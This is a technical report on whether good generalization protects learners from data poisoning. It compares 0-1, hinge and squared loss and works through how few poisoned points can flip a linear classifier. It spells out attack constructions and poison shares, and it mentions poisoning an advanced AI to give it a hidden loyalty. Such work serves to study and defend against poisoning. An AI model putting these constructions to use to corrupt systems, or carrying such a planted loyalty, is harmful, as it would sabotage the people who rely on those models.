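# Does good generalization rule out data poisoning? 0-1 loss, hinge loss and the influence argument

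## What is data poisoning, and what does good generalization promise?

Data poisoning is the corruption of a machine-learning system by someone who controls part of its training data. The attacker need not alter the training program or the finished model, because ordinary training on the examples they supply corrupts the system. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes an early case in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Researchers wrote training examples of spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate email, and the filters trained on them began to reject legitimate mail.

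Getting such examples into a training set can be easy. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) points out that the builders of large datasets collect data from anonymous and unverified sources on the web, so an outsider can post corrupted data and wait for a program to collect it.

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems behave as intended, worry that a small malicious part of the training data may determine how a whole system behaves. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which its publisher labels a rough research note, considers an attacker who uses poisoned data to give an advanced system a hidden loyalty. According to the note, the catastrophic version of this attack would involve much more capable future AI.

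A learner that performs well on data it has never seen has presumably picked up a broad pattern. A small group of examples should have little effect on such a pattern, so we might doubt that a few bad ones could do so much. Whether this reasoning holds depends on how we define poisoning and good performance.

### The poisoning game

Theorists usually describe poisoning as a game between a learner and an attacker. In the version that Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, use, play goes as follows:

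1. A clean training set of n points comes from some distribution. Each point is a pair (x, y), where x is the input (for instance a list of d numbers) and y is a label, +1 or −1.
2. The attacker looks at the clean points and adds εn points of their own choosing. The number ε is the poison share.
3. The learner trains on the clean and poisoned points together and arrives at a model θ.
4. The score is the average loss of θ on fresh, clean points from the original distribution. The attacker wants it high and the learner wants it low.

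Poisoned points never appear in the final test, so they can hurt the learner only by changing θ.

The attacker in this game knows the clean data and the learning algorithm. Steinhardt and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that security shouldn't depend on secrecy and that a determined attacker can often work out how a system operates. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) also lets the attacker see the test set. Real attackers usually know less, so a guarantee against such a well-informed attacker also covers them, but an attack that succeeds in the game may fail in practice.

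The poison share ε is the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean points. Adding 3,000 poisoned points to 100,000 clean ones gives ε = 0.03, although the poison makes up only 2.9% of the 103,000 points the learner sees. Some papers instead use η, the poisoned fraction of the combined set. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) defines additive noise this way, letting an attacker with budget η add nη/(1 − η) points, rounded down, to n clean points. With 100,000 clean points and η = 0.03, the attacker can add 3,092 points instead of 3,000. For smaller shares, the difference hardly matters.

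It matters more whether the attacker can only add points or can also remove them. In the oldest model of contamination in statistics, due to Peter Huber, the adversary adds points without seeing the sample. At the other extreme, the adversary sees the sample first and can both add and remove points, which *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) calls strong contamination. The poisoning game falls between the two, since its attacker sees the sample but can only add points. Removal gives an attacker extra power because, if the clean data contain ten examples of some rare case, an attacker who can overwrite ten points can erase that case.

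Learning theorists also distinguish attackers who overwrite a random part of the data ("malicious noise") from attackers who read the whole dataset and then choose which points to overwrite ("nasty noise"). In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that being able to choose the points makes little difference to what efficient algorithms can learn if the algorithm has to work for every distribution of inputs. But if the distribution is fixed in advance, the rates of the two kinds of noise that efficient algorithms can tolerate may differ by an arbitrarily large factor, given a standard cryptographic assumption. Results about replacing data therefore don't automatically apply to adding data, or vice versa. Adding data is the more realistic threat for most deployed systems. Steinhardt and colleagues note that such systems constantly take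 in new reviews, claims and user feedback, whereas an attacker must break into the system to alter stored data.

### What the attacker wants

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts attacks by their aim. A broad attack, often called an "indiscriminate" or "availability" attack, raises the average error on clean test data. A targeted attack changes the prediction on inputs the attacker has chosen, perhaps just one. A backdoor makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. Backdoors require more work from the attacker, who must poison the training data and later give the trained model an input containing the trigger.

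In the poisoning game, these aims differ only in step 4. A broad attack is scored on the average over all clean inputs, a targeted attack on the answer for one input x\*, and a backdoor on the answers for inputs that carry the trigger. There are also intermediate cases, such as the attacks NIST describes on a subpopulation, meaning all inputs that share certain features.

Good generalization, in its usual sense, is a claim about average error, so it bears directly on broad attacks and only loosely on other attacks. Broad attacks usually show up in ordinary performance metrics, according to NIST. Targeted attacks are harder to detect because they barely change overall performance (*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, 2025). For example, if a targeted attack flips the answer on an input that makes up one millionth of the test distribution, the average error rises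 by one millionth.

### Three ways to count a mistake

A loss function assigns a number to each prediction, with higher numbers for worse predictions. Loss functions are easy to compare on linear classifiers. A linear classifier has a weight θᵢ for each of the d input numbers xᵢ. It computes the score ⟨θ, x⟩ = θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d and predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Multiplying the score by the true label y gives the margin, m = y⟨θ, x⟩, which is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. A large negative margin means that the point lies far on the wrong side of the boundary.

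In terms of the margin, the three losses are:

- 0-1 loss: 1 if m ≤ 0, and 0 otherwise
- hinge loss: max(0, 1 − m)
- squared loss: (y − ⟨θ, x⟩)², which equals (1 − m)² when y is +1 or −1

| Point | Margin m | 0-1 loss | Hinge loss | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Slightly wrong | −0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.21 |
| Very wrong | −100 | 1 | 101 | 10,201 |

Squared loss oddly penalizes the correctly classified point, because its score of 2 overshoots the target of 1. The very wrong point in the last row matters most for poisoning. In a training set of 100,000 points, it contributes 0.00001 to the average 0-1 loss, about 0.001 to the average hinge loss and about 0.1 to the average squared loss.

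The attacker also chooses x. If the attacker multiplies that point's input by 1,000, its margin drops to −100,000. Its 0-1 loss is still 1, but its hinge loss is now 100,001, so this one point adds about 1 to the average over the whole training set. This is why Steinhardt and colleagues remark that even a single poisoned point can, in some cases, change a naive learner's model arbitrarily.

### Why learners minimise a substitute

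Most of the theory concerns a simple kind of learner, the empirical risk minimiser, which chooses from a class of models the one with the lowest average loss on the training set. With 0-1 loss, this is the model that makes the fewest training mistakes.

Finding the linear classifier with the fewest training mistakes is NP-hard unless some classifier gets every training point right, as the lecture notes *Machine Learning 7* state. No known algorithm does it in reasonable time on every large dataset, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The usual method of improving θ in small steps does not help either. A slight change in θ leaves the number of mistakes unchanged until some point crosses the boundary, so the count cannot be used to choose a direction.

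An attacker can always create the hard case, in which no classifier gets every training point right. Even if a linear classifier separates the clean data perfectly, the attacker only needs to add a copy of one clean point with its label reversed.

Learners therefore replace 0-1 loss with a surrogate loss that is easier to minimise. Hinge loss is a common choice because it is convex in θ, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill does not get stuck in a local minimum that is higher than the global one. It is also never smaller than 0-1 loss, so a low average hinge loss guarantees a low error rate. The support vector machine, a classic linear classifier, minimises average hinge loss plus a penalty on the size of θ. *Lecture 10*, a set of course notes on surrogate losses, derives this form from the search for the boundary with the widest margin.

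The learner therefore minimises something different from what its users care about. In the experiments of Koh and colleagues, the learner mainly minimises hinge loss, while the game is scored by 0-1 error on the test set. The cap of 1 per point, which makes 0-1 loss seem to protect against poisoning, applies to the score but not to the objective the learner minimises.

### What generalization means

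A model generalizes when its average loss on the training set is close to its average loss on fresh data from the same distribution. Even a useless model can meet this definition, because a binary classifier that guesses at random gets about half of the examples wrong in both cases. When people say that a learner generalizes well, they usually also mean that its training loss is low.

For one classifier, chosen before anyone looks at the data, the gap between training and test error behaves like the error in an opinion poll. With 95% confidence, test error exceeds training error by at most √(log(1/δ)/2n), where δ = 0.05 and n is the number of training points. The course notes *Some Statistical Learning Theory* give this bound as 0.39 for 10 points, 0.12 for 100, 0.04 for 1,000 and 0.01 for 10,000. According to the notes, the calculation does not apply to a learned classifier. A learner searches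 through many classifiers for one that does well on the training set, so it tends to find those whose training error is low by chance. A class rich enough to memorise every label always contains a model with zero training error, whatever its error on new data.

Uniform convergence deals with this by guaranteeing that training error and test error are close for every model in the class at once, so it doesn't matter how the learner chose its model.

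How close they are depends on the richness of the class, which theorists measure by its VC dimension (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis). The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Blanc and colleagues restate the classical result that, computing time aside, a class is learnable from clean data if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

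Linear classifiers in d dimensions whose boundary passes through the origin have VC dimension exactly d. It is at least d because they can fit any ±1 labels on the d points that have a 1 in one coordinate and 0 everywhere else, by setting each weight θᵢ to the label of point i. It is at most d because any d + 1 points have a labeling that no such classifier can fit. Any d + 1 points in d dimensions satisfy a₁x₁ + … + a_{d+1}x_{d+1} = 0 for some coefficients aᵢ that are not all zero. Label each point with the sign of its aᵢ, or with either label if aᵢ is zero. A classifier that got every label right would make each term aᵢ⟨θ, xᵢ⟩ with a nonzero coefficient positive, but the terms add up to zero.

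By the uniform convergence bound, with high probability over the draw of the clean data, the gap between training error and test error is at most a constant times √(d/n) for every classifier in the class simultaneously. The bound holds because a class of VC dimension d can produce at most about (2.72n/d)^d of the 2ⁿ possible labelings of n points, so the learner is in effect choosing from a much shorter list. Applying the opinion-poll argument to the whole list at once gives √(d/n) up to a logarithmic factor, which a more careful proof removes.

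For d = 1,000 and n = 100,000, √(d/n) = √0.01 = 0.1, or ten percentage points if the constant is 1. The poll formula for a single fixed classifier gives about 0.004 at the same n, so allowing a choice among all linear classifiers makes the bound much larger. Halving the bound takes four times as much data.

The bound covers the worst case over all distributions, and actual gaps are often much smaller. One of the datasets that Steinhardt and colleagues use has 25,000 IMDB reviews, with 89,527 distinct words as features. For this dataset, √(d/n) is about 1.9, so the bound guarantees nothing, because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Without poisoning, their classifier still gets 88% of the test reviews right.

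Hinge loss needs a different bound because it has no maximum. Steinhardt and colleagues restrict θ to a length of at most ρ and assume that clean inputs have length at most R. With probability 1 − δ, the gap is at most ρR(√(4/n) + √(log(1/δ)/2n)). This bound does not depend on the dimension d, and for n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05 it is about 0.01 times ρR.

Both bounds compare a model's performance on fresh data with its performance on the clean part of the training set. They hold for every model in the class, including one learned from poisoned data. So whatever points the attacker adds, a poisoned model that does badly on fresh data must also do badly, to within the bound, on the clean training points.

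### From shares to counts

Results about poisoning usually give the share an attacker needs as a formula in d or n. For a model with d = 1,000 weights the formulas correspond to these numbers of points:

| Poison share ε | Points when n = 100,000 | Points when n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, for example 0.1 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1/√d ≈ 0.032 | 3,162 | 31,623 |
| 1/d = 0.001 | 100 | 1,000 |
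| 1/n | 1 | 1 |

If an attack must poison a 1/d share of the training set, the defender can force the attacker to poison more points by collecting more clean data for the same model. If a 1/n share is enough, more data does not help, because the attacker needs only one point however large the training set grows. A 1/d share also stops making sense when the model has more weights than there are training points, because the share is then less than one point. For the IMDB reviews, it would be about a quarter of one review.

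## Why does good generalization seem to rule poisoning out?

Under 0-1 loss, a poisoned point can add at most one mistake to a classifier's total, however extreme its input is. Together with uniform convergence, this implies that an attacker needs a constant share of the training data to cause a high average error. A 1/d share would be far too small, and a single point would have almost no effect.

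### Counting mistakes

Suppose that some classifier f in the class labels every clean point correctly, and that the learner is an empirical risk minimiser for 0-1 loss. The argument then takes four steps:

1. Since f gets all n clean points right, it can only make mistakes on the εn poisoned points. It therefore makes at most εn mistakes on the combined training set.
2. The learner chooses the classifier with the fewest mistakes on the combined set, so its choice also makes at most εn mistakes.
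3. Even if all of these mistakes fall on clean points, the chosen classifier's error rate on the clean training points is at most εn/n = ε.
4. By uniform convergence, its error rate on fresh clean points is at most ε plus the gap, which is about √(d/n).

With d = 1,000 and n = 100,000, as before, the gap is about 0.1, so the bound on test error is 0.1 before any attack. Each poisoned point raises the bound by 0.00001, so a hundred raise it to 0.101. An attacker who wants a test error of 0.3 needs a poison share of at least 0.2, or 20,000 points. If the defender collects 10 million clean points, the gap shrinks to 0.01 and the same attacker needs at least 2.9 million poisoned points.

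The argument also works if no classifier is perfect. If the best one misclassifies a fraction e of the clean training points, it makes at most (e + ε)n mistakes on the combined set, and the bound becomes e + ε plus the gap.

Poison with correct labels does no harm here. If every poisoned point carries the label that f gives it, f makes no mistakes on the combined set. The classifier the learner chooses then makes none either, so its test error is at most the gap, whatever the poison share. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, in *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*, proved a related result about an adversary who can replace each training example with probability p but must use correct labels. As long as some classifier in the class has zero error, learners can still reach a low average error against this adversary. They also report that this guarantee can fail if the adversary sees the examples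 before choosing which to replace. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) explains that the adversary can then keep examples from part of the input space out of the training data, so the learner has to guess there. An attacker who can only add points cannot do this.

### No learner can do much better

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li studied how much malicious noise any learner could tolerate. Under malicious noise, each training example independently has probability η of coming from an adversary, who may choose any input and any label. The adversary knows the true classifier, the distribution of clean data and the learner's internal state. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error rate below α once η reaches α/(1 + α), whatever loss it minimises and however much data and computing time it has.

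Diochnos gives a short version of the proof that uses only two inputs, u and v. Two classifiers in the class agree on u and disagree on v. One of them is the true classifier, and the learner has to find out which. A clean input is u with probability 1 − α and v with probability α. Whenever the adversary gets to choose an example, they supply v with the wrong label. For α = 0.1 and η = 1/11, the learner can expect these examples in a training set of 110:

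| Example | Probability | Expected number |
|---|---|---|
| u with its correct label | (1 − η)(1 − α) | 90 |
| v with its correct label | (1 − η)α | 10 |
| v with the wrong label | η | 10 |

In the training data, v appears equally often with either label. If the other classifier were the true one, the last two rows would swap and the data would look the same. More data would not help, because the proportions would stay the same. So the learner has to guess, and a wrong guess about v gives it an error rate of α. The two rows are equal when (1 − η)α = η, which gives η = α/(1 + α). If η is higher, the adversary can supply clean examples for the excess.

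The limit on η is a fraction of the combined set. The corresponding poison share is η/(1 − η), which equals α, or 10 poisoned points for every 100 clean ones in the example. So no learner can guarantee an error rate below ε against a poison share of ε. By the counting argument, the 0-1 minimiser's error is at most ε plus the gap, so with plenty of data, minimising the number of mistakes is close to the best possible defence in the worst case.

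*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey, gives the limit as 2α/(1 + 2α), which is nearly twice as high for small α. The higher limit applies to classifiers that may answer at random. A classifier that tosses a coin whenever it sees v is wrong about v only half the time, so v has to be twice as common to do the same damage.

Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that Kearns and Li's proof relies on a specially chosen distribution, but an attacker may not need one. In Diochnos's example, the inputs are strings of zeros and ones, all equally likely, and each classifier's output depends only on the number of ones in the string. The 0-1 minimiser for this class groups the training examples by their number of ones and takes a majority vote in each group. The attacker picks groups with a total probability of at least α and flips slightly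 more than half of the labels in each. This reverses the votes and forces a test error of at least α. If the strings are long and the sample is large, the attacker only has to flip slightly more than α/2 of all labels.

Flipping labels takes fewer changes than adding points because each flip removes a correct vote and adds a wrong one. An attacker who can only add points would need a share slightly above α to outvote the same groups. In either case, the required share stays constant as the training set grows.

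The attack works because the wrong labels are concentrated in a few groups. They would do much less damage if they were scattered at random. Suppose random noise flips each label with probability η < 1/2. A classifier with true error R then disagrees with an expected fraction η + (1 − 2η)R of the noisy labels. At η = 0.4 this is 0.4 + 0.2R, which still rises with R, so the classifier with the lowest true error has the fewest expected disagreements. Given enough data, a 0-1 minimiser can therefore tolerate random label noise at any rate below one half. Diochnos credits this observation to Dana Angluin and Philip Laird.

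### Testing on contaminated data

The counting argument applies to one kind of learner. A second argument covers all learners, including neural networks, but it assumes a weaker attacker, who draws the poisoned points from a fixed distribution without seeing the clean sample. The collected data are then a random sample from a mixture of poisoned and clean data, with η the poisoned fraction.

Suppose that a developer sets some of the collected data aside at random, trains a model on the rest and tests it on the held-out part. Let δ now stand for the model's 0-1 error rate on the mixture. The developer can estimate δ from the held-out points, and by the opinion-poll formula 10,000 of them are enough to bound it to within about 0.01. Since the mixture consists of clean and poisoned points,

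δ = (1 − η) × (error on clean points) + η × (error on poisoned points).

The last term cannot be negative, so the error on clean points is at most δ/(1 − η), which equals (1 + ε)δ. For example, with η = 0.03 and δ = 0.02, the clean error is at most 0.0206.

The clean error reaches this maximum when the model reproduces the poison perfectly. The poisoned points in the held-out set then count as correct, so all of the measured error comes from clean points. Even then, a small amount of poison can hide very little clean error, because most held-out points are clean.

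This is perhaps the simplest form of the idea that good generalization rules out poisoning. The developer doesn't need to know which points are poisoned, how the model works or what its VC dimension is. But the poison must not depend on the sample. An attacker who had seen all the clean points could add correctly labelled copies of some of them. A model that memorised its training data would then correctly label the held-out points that had copies in the training data, so it would do better on held-out data than on fresh data.

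The bound is also silent about small sets of inputs. Let A be a set that has probability p under the clean distribution. If a model gets every input in A wrong, this adds p to its clean error, so the bound rules it out only if p is greater than δ/(1 − η). In general, the error rate within A can be as high as δ/((1 − η)p), up to a maximum of 1. For δ = 0.02 and η = 0.01, this gives:

| Probability of A | Highest possible error rate within A |
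|---|---|
| 50% | 4% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 2% or less | 100% |

For instance, a model that screens product reviews could be wrong about every review of one company and still have a held-out error of 2%, if that company receives less than 2% of the reviews. A targeted attack on a single input usually affects a much smaller part of the distribution than that.

### What the counting argument needs

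The counting argument depends on four conditions:

1. The learner minimises 0-1 loss. The first step uses the cap of one mistake per poisoned point, and the second step uses the fact that the learner makes no more mistakes than f. If the learner minimises hinge loss, one extreme point can make the total loss of f as large as the attacker likes, so the comparison with f no longer limits the learner's error on clean points.
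2. The number of clean points n is much larger than d. Otherwise the gap is so large that the bound is useless even without poison. More data is also necessary to tolerate noise close to Kearns and Li's limit. According to *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise*, a learner that has to reach error α at a noise rate Δ below the limit needs on the order of α/Δ² + d/Δ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. For α = 0.1, Δ = 0.01 and d = 1,000, this comes to about 100,000.
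3. The uniform convergence bound holds for every model in the class at once. The attacker sees the clean sample and can steer the learner towards a classifier that fits this sample by luck. A bound for one classifier, fixed in advance, would not cover that choice. Kearns and Li similarly remark that their adversary gains no power from seeing all the examples before choosing the errors.
4. Only average error counts. The bound on test error is ε plus the gap, and a set of inputs with a smaller probability than this can be entirely wrong.

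The mixture argument needs only the fourth condition, but it adds the requirement that the poison come from a fixed distribution.

### Why learners cannot simply count mistakes

The first of the four conditions is the hardest to meet in practice. As we saw, finding the linear classifier with the fewest training mistakes is NP-hard when none fits every point. Diochnos reproduces a proof by Angluin and Laird that shows where the difficulty comes from, using a simpler class of classifiers called monotone conjunctions. Each monotone conjunction has a list of input positions and predicts +1 if the input has a 1 in all of them.

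The proof turns a network of k nodes into a dataset. For each node i, there is one positive example with a 0 in position i and 1s elsewhere. For each link between two nodes i and j, there are k + 1 copies of a negative example with 0s in positions i and j and 1s elsewhere. A conjunction that lists all k positions classifies every negative example correctly and makes k mistakes, one on each positive example. Misclassifying the example for one link causes k + 1 mistakes, so the best conjunction classifies all the negative examples correctly, which requires listing at least one end of every link. Each listed position adds one mistake on a positive example, so the conjunction with the fewest mistakes corresponds to the smallest set of nodes that touches every link. Finding this set is the vertex cover problem, a standard NP-hard problem.

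An approximate solution would be enough for the counting argument. If an algorithm always found a classifier with at most r times the minimum number of mistakes, that classifier would make at most rεn mistakes, and its test error would be at most rε plus the gap. For r = 2, the attacker would still need to poison a constant share of the training data. Kearns and Li proved that approximately minimizing mistakes and learning with malicious noise are equivalent up to constant factors. An efficient algorithm that comes within a factor r of the fewest mistakes gives an efficient learner that tolerates malicious noise at a rate of α/(8r). Conversely, an efficient learner that tolerates a rate of α/r, and whose output belongs to the same class, gives an algorithm that comes within a factor 2r.

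For linear classifiers, even approximately minimising 0-1 loss to within any constant factor is computationally hard (*Learning Halfspaces and Neural Networks with Random Initialization*, 2015). *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (2020) states this result under the assumption that P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that NP-hard problems have no efficient algorithms.

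These results apply to algorithms that must output a linear classifier. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) points out that no NP-hardness results are known for algorithms that may output any kind of classifier. The evidence that these less restricted algorithms face the same difficulty depends on stronger assumptions from cryptography and from the study of problems that seem hard on average.

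A problem that is hard in the worst case can still have efficient algorithms in special cases. In Diochnos's example with strings of zeros and ones, minimising the 0-1 loss only requires counting votes, which takes one pass through the data. Linear classifiers also become easier to learn under certain distributions of inputs or restricted kinds of label noise. Kearns and Li give a general method for making an efficient learner robust, which trains it repeatedly on samples small enough that some contain no poison. But this method tolerates a noise rate of only about α/d, up to a logarithmic factor.

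Since most learners in practice minimise a surrogate loss rather than 0-1 loss, the counting argument does not cover the models they produce.

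## How does the answer change when the learner minimises hinge loss?

Under hinge loss, the fraction of the training data an attacker must poison depends on how large the true model's loss on a single poisoned point can be, and therefore on the maximum norm allowed for poisoned inputs.

### The 1/B rule

Suppose some linear classifier f has zero hinge loss on the clean data, so every clean point has a margin of at least 1. Let B be f's largest possible loss on one poisoned point. The counting argument for 0-1 loss still works, with B in place of 1. The total loss of f on the combined training set is at most εnB, and the learner minimises this total, so the classifier it chooses has no greater total loss. That classifier's average hinge loss on the clean training points is then at most εB, and so is its error rate on them.

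An attacker who wants a clean training error of α therefore needs a poison share of at least α/B. If B is 1,000, this guarantee is a thousand times weaker than the one for 0-1 loss.

Comparing f with the classifier whose weights are all zero shows when f stops being the learner's best choice. The all-zero classifier scores every point 0, so its hinge loss is 1 on each of the n + εn points. If f has the full loss of B on every poisoned point, its total loss is εnB. Once ε exceeds 1/(B − 1), the all-zero classifier has the lower total, and a learner that minimises hinge loss cannot choose f. The learner might still find another classifier that is nearly as accurate as f, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the attack works. The attack does work on some datasets, where a poisoned share of about 1/B is enough.

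If f has weights of length ρ and the poisoned inputs have length at most R, then f's score on a poisoned point is at most ρR in absolute value, so B = 1 + ρR. The attacker reaches this maximum by choosing an input of length R in the direction of f's weights and labelling it −1. *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise* (2013) describes the same strategy, in which an adversary concentrates all the noise directly opposite the target.

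The attacker controls R, but ρ depends on the clean data. Suppose clean inputs have length at most 1 and lie at least γ from the boundary. Weights of length 1/γ then give every clean point a margin of at least 1. If poisoned inputs also have length at most 1, B is 1 + 1/γ, so the critical share is about γ.

### A worked example

The following example is original to this report, and its arithmetic can be checked by hand. Let d = 1,000 and n = 100,000. The clean inputs are the 1,000 unit vectors e_j, with a 1 in position j and 0s elsewhere. Each appears 100 times with the same label σ_j, which is either +1 or −1. The classifier with weights σ = (σ₁, …, σ_d) gives every clean point a margin of exactly 1. Each fresh test point is equally likely to be any of these 1,000 inputs and has that input's label.

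The poisoned points are identical, each with input cσ, for some positive number c, and label −1. The learner minimises hinge loss plus a tiny penalty on the squared length of θ.

Apart from the signs σ_j, the data treat all 1,000 weights alike. The penalty ensures that there is only one minimiser, so the minimiser must treat them alike too, and it has the form θ = sσ for some number s. Each clean point then has margin s, and each poisoned point has margin −cds. Ignoring the tiny penalty and dividing by n, the learner minimises

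(1 − s) + ε·max(0, 1 + cds)

over values of s up to 1. If s increases a little, the first term falls by the same amount and the second rises by εcd times that amount. So if ε is below 1/(cd), the learner increases s to 1 and classifies every clean point correctly. If ε is above 1/(cd), it lowers s until the second term reaches zero, at s = −1/(cd). Every clean point now has a negative margin, so the test error is 100%.

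| c | Length of poisoned input | Loss B of the true model on a poisoned point | Poisoned points needed | Share | Clean error of the 0-1 minimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√d ≈ 0.032 | 1, the same as clean inputs | 32.6 | 3,163 | about 1/√d | 0.1% |
| 1 | 31.6 | 1,001 | 101 | about 1/d | 0.1% |
| just above 100 | just above 3,162 | just above 100,001 | 1 | 1/n | 0% |

In each row the critical share is exactly 1/(B − 1), the point at which the all-zero classifier overtakes the true one.

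Poisoned points can do this much damage, even with norms no larger than those of the clean points, because of their direction. A clean point has only one nonzero input, so it pushes on only one weight during training. The 100 copies of e_j each push θ_j towards σ_j with a force of 1. A poisoned point pushes on all 1,000 weights, with a force of c on each. The poison's push exceeds the clean data's push on every weight once the number of poisoned points times c exceeds 100.

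An attacker who could only flip labels would do much worse. Each weight would then depend only on the labels of its own 100 points, and the attacker would have to flip 51 of those labels to reverse it. Reversing every weight would take 51,000 flips.

These attacks would barely affect a learner that minimised 0-1 loss. With 101 or 3,163 poisoned points, the best it can do is get one of the 1,000 directions wrong. For example, it can set 999 of the weights to σ_j and the remaining one to −1,000σ_j. The score on the poisoned input is then −c, which matches the label −1. This classifier gets all the poison right and makes 100 mistakes on clean points, fewer than the true model makes on the poison. With only one poisoned point, the learner makes fewer mistakes by getting that point wrong, and its clean error is zero.

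A learner that minimises hinge loss alone can still give up a single direction. Being wrong by about 1,000 on 100 points gives the same total loss as being slightly wrong on all 100,000, so without the penalty the two solutions tie. The penalty breaks the tie in favour of small, equal weights, which give lower accuracy. Gradient descent, the usual method of improving the weights in small steps, also reaches this solution without a penalty if it starts from zero and uses the whole training set at every step, because each step then changes all the weights by equal amounts. The damage therefore depends on how the learner chooses among classifiers with nearly the same loss.

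### Squared loss does damage earlier

Suppose that the learner in this example minimises squared loss instead, and that poisoned inputs have length 1, so c = 1/√d. The objective is now (1 − s)² + ε(1 + s√d)², and setting its derivative to zero gives

s = (1 − ε√d)/(1 + εd).

The average squared loss on clean test points is (1 − s)²:

| Poisoned points | s | Squared loss on clean test points | Clean test points misclassified |
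|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.009 | 0% |
| 100 (share 1/d) | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0% |
| 1,000 (share 0.01) | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0% |
| 3,163 (share just above 1/√d) | just below 0 | 1.00 | 100% |

Under squared loss, a poisoned share of 1/d is enough to cut all the scores roughly in half, whereas 100 points of this length would have had no effect under hinge loss. This is because the slope of squared loss grows with the error, while the slope of hinge loss stays the same however wrong a prediction is. The true model's score on a poisoned input is 31.6 and the label is −1, so its squared loss is about 1,064, and 1/B is again close to 1/d.

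But no prediction changes sign until the share of poisoned points passes 1/√d. So whether 100 poisoned points do harm depends on both the training loss and the test loss. They would ruin a model whose users need accurate numbers, such as predicted prices, but would not affect a spam filter that only uses the sign of the score.

### Other convex losses do not close the gap

*Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) shows that switching to another convex surrogate loss can't do much better than hinge loss in the worst case. The paper doesn't discuss attackers, but its setting covers poisoning. Inputs have length at most 1, and some linear classifier with weights of length at most ρ gives all but a fraction ν of the data a margin of at least 1. We can treat that fraction as the poison. The classifier that minimises hinge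 loss then has an error rate of at most (ρ + 1)ν on the whole dataset, which is the 1/B rule with R = 1.

For any convex loss, there is data on which the error is at least ν(ρ + 1)/2 or 1/2, whichever is smaller. In the worked example, ρ is √1,000 ≈ 31.6. For weights of this length and ν = 0.01, minimising hinge loss guarantees an error of at most 33%, while no convex loss can guarantee an error below 16%. The 0-1 minimiser's error would be at most 1%.

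The construction for this lower bound has three groups of points on a line. Most points are positive and lie slightly to the right of zero, a minority are negative and lie slightly to the left, and a fraction ν lie far to the left but have positive labels. Classifying the minority correctly would put the distant points far on the wrong side of the boundary, where their hinge loss is large, so the learner gets a lower total loss by classifying everything as positive. With ρ = 31.6, 1% of distant points can make the learner misclassify a group that makes up 16% of the data.

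If the clean points can lie arbitrarily close to the boundary, there is no useful guarantee. Ben-David and colleagues give another example on a line. Positive clean points lie at M and negative ones at −M, while a fraction ν of mislabelled points lie at −1 and +1. For ν = 0.01 and M = 0.01, the clean points pull the weight up with a total force of 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, and the mislabelled points pull it down with a force of 0.01. The weight becomes negative, so the learner misclassifies every clean point.

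Squared hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m)², has an even weaker guarantee, because its worst-case error grows with the square of ρ. For ρ = 1,000, about 1.6 bad points in 100,000 can force an error of 12.5%, whereas with hinge loss the same fraction can cause an error of at most 1.6%. Exponential loss, which the boosting algorithm AdaBoost minimises, is worse still, while logistic loss behaves much like hinge loss.

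*Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise* (Long and Servedio, 2011) proves a similar limit for malicious noise. In its setting, clean and poisoned inputs both have length at most 1, and clean points lie at least a distance γ from the boundary. At a noise rate of 16αγ, an adversary can leave a learner that minimises a smooth convex loss with only an exponentially small probability of reaching an error rate of α. The usual penalties on the size of the weights do not prevent this. The paper's definition of a convex loss excludes hinge loss because it has a kink, but the result of Ben-David and colleagues covers it. In the worked example, γ is 1/√d, and the attack with inputs of length 1 also needs a poisoned share of about γ.

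They also give an efficient algorithm that doesn't minimise a convex loss and tolerates slightly more noise, by a factor of about √log(1/γ). The limit that Kearns and Li proved for all learners, α/(1 + α), is still far higher and does not depend on γ.

### Convex losses can fail without an attacker

Random label noise can also cause learners that minimise a convex loss to fail, although a 0-1 minimiser with enough data tolerates such noise at any rate below one half. In *The perils of being unhinged*, Long and Servedio (2021) restate their earlier theorem about a broad class of smooth convex losses that includes logistic loss. For any noise rate between 0 and 1/2 and any loss in this class, the learner misclassifies half of the clean data on some dataset with three distinct points, even though a linear classifier separates the clean data perfectly. The dataset depends on the noise rate, so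 a learner might still do well on a given dataset if the noise is low enough.

Hinge loss also falls outside this class, again because of its kink. *Noise Tolerance under Risk Minimization* (2011) gives an example in which label noise makes the hinge-loss minimiser misclassify an input. The inputs are the numbers 5 and 10, with label −1, and 11, with label +1. Random noise flips 30% of the labels. A classifier wx + b that gives all three inputs a margin of at least 1 must rise by at least 2 between 10 and 11. Its score at 5 is therefore at most −11, and its loss there is at least 12 when the noise flips that label. The minimiser has a gentler slope, with a score of −1 at 5 and +1 at 11, which makes the score at 10 positive and therefore wrong. Its average loss is 0.82, compared with at least 0.84 for any classifier that gets all three inputs right.

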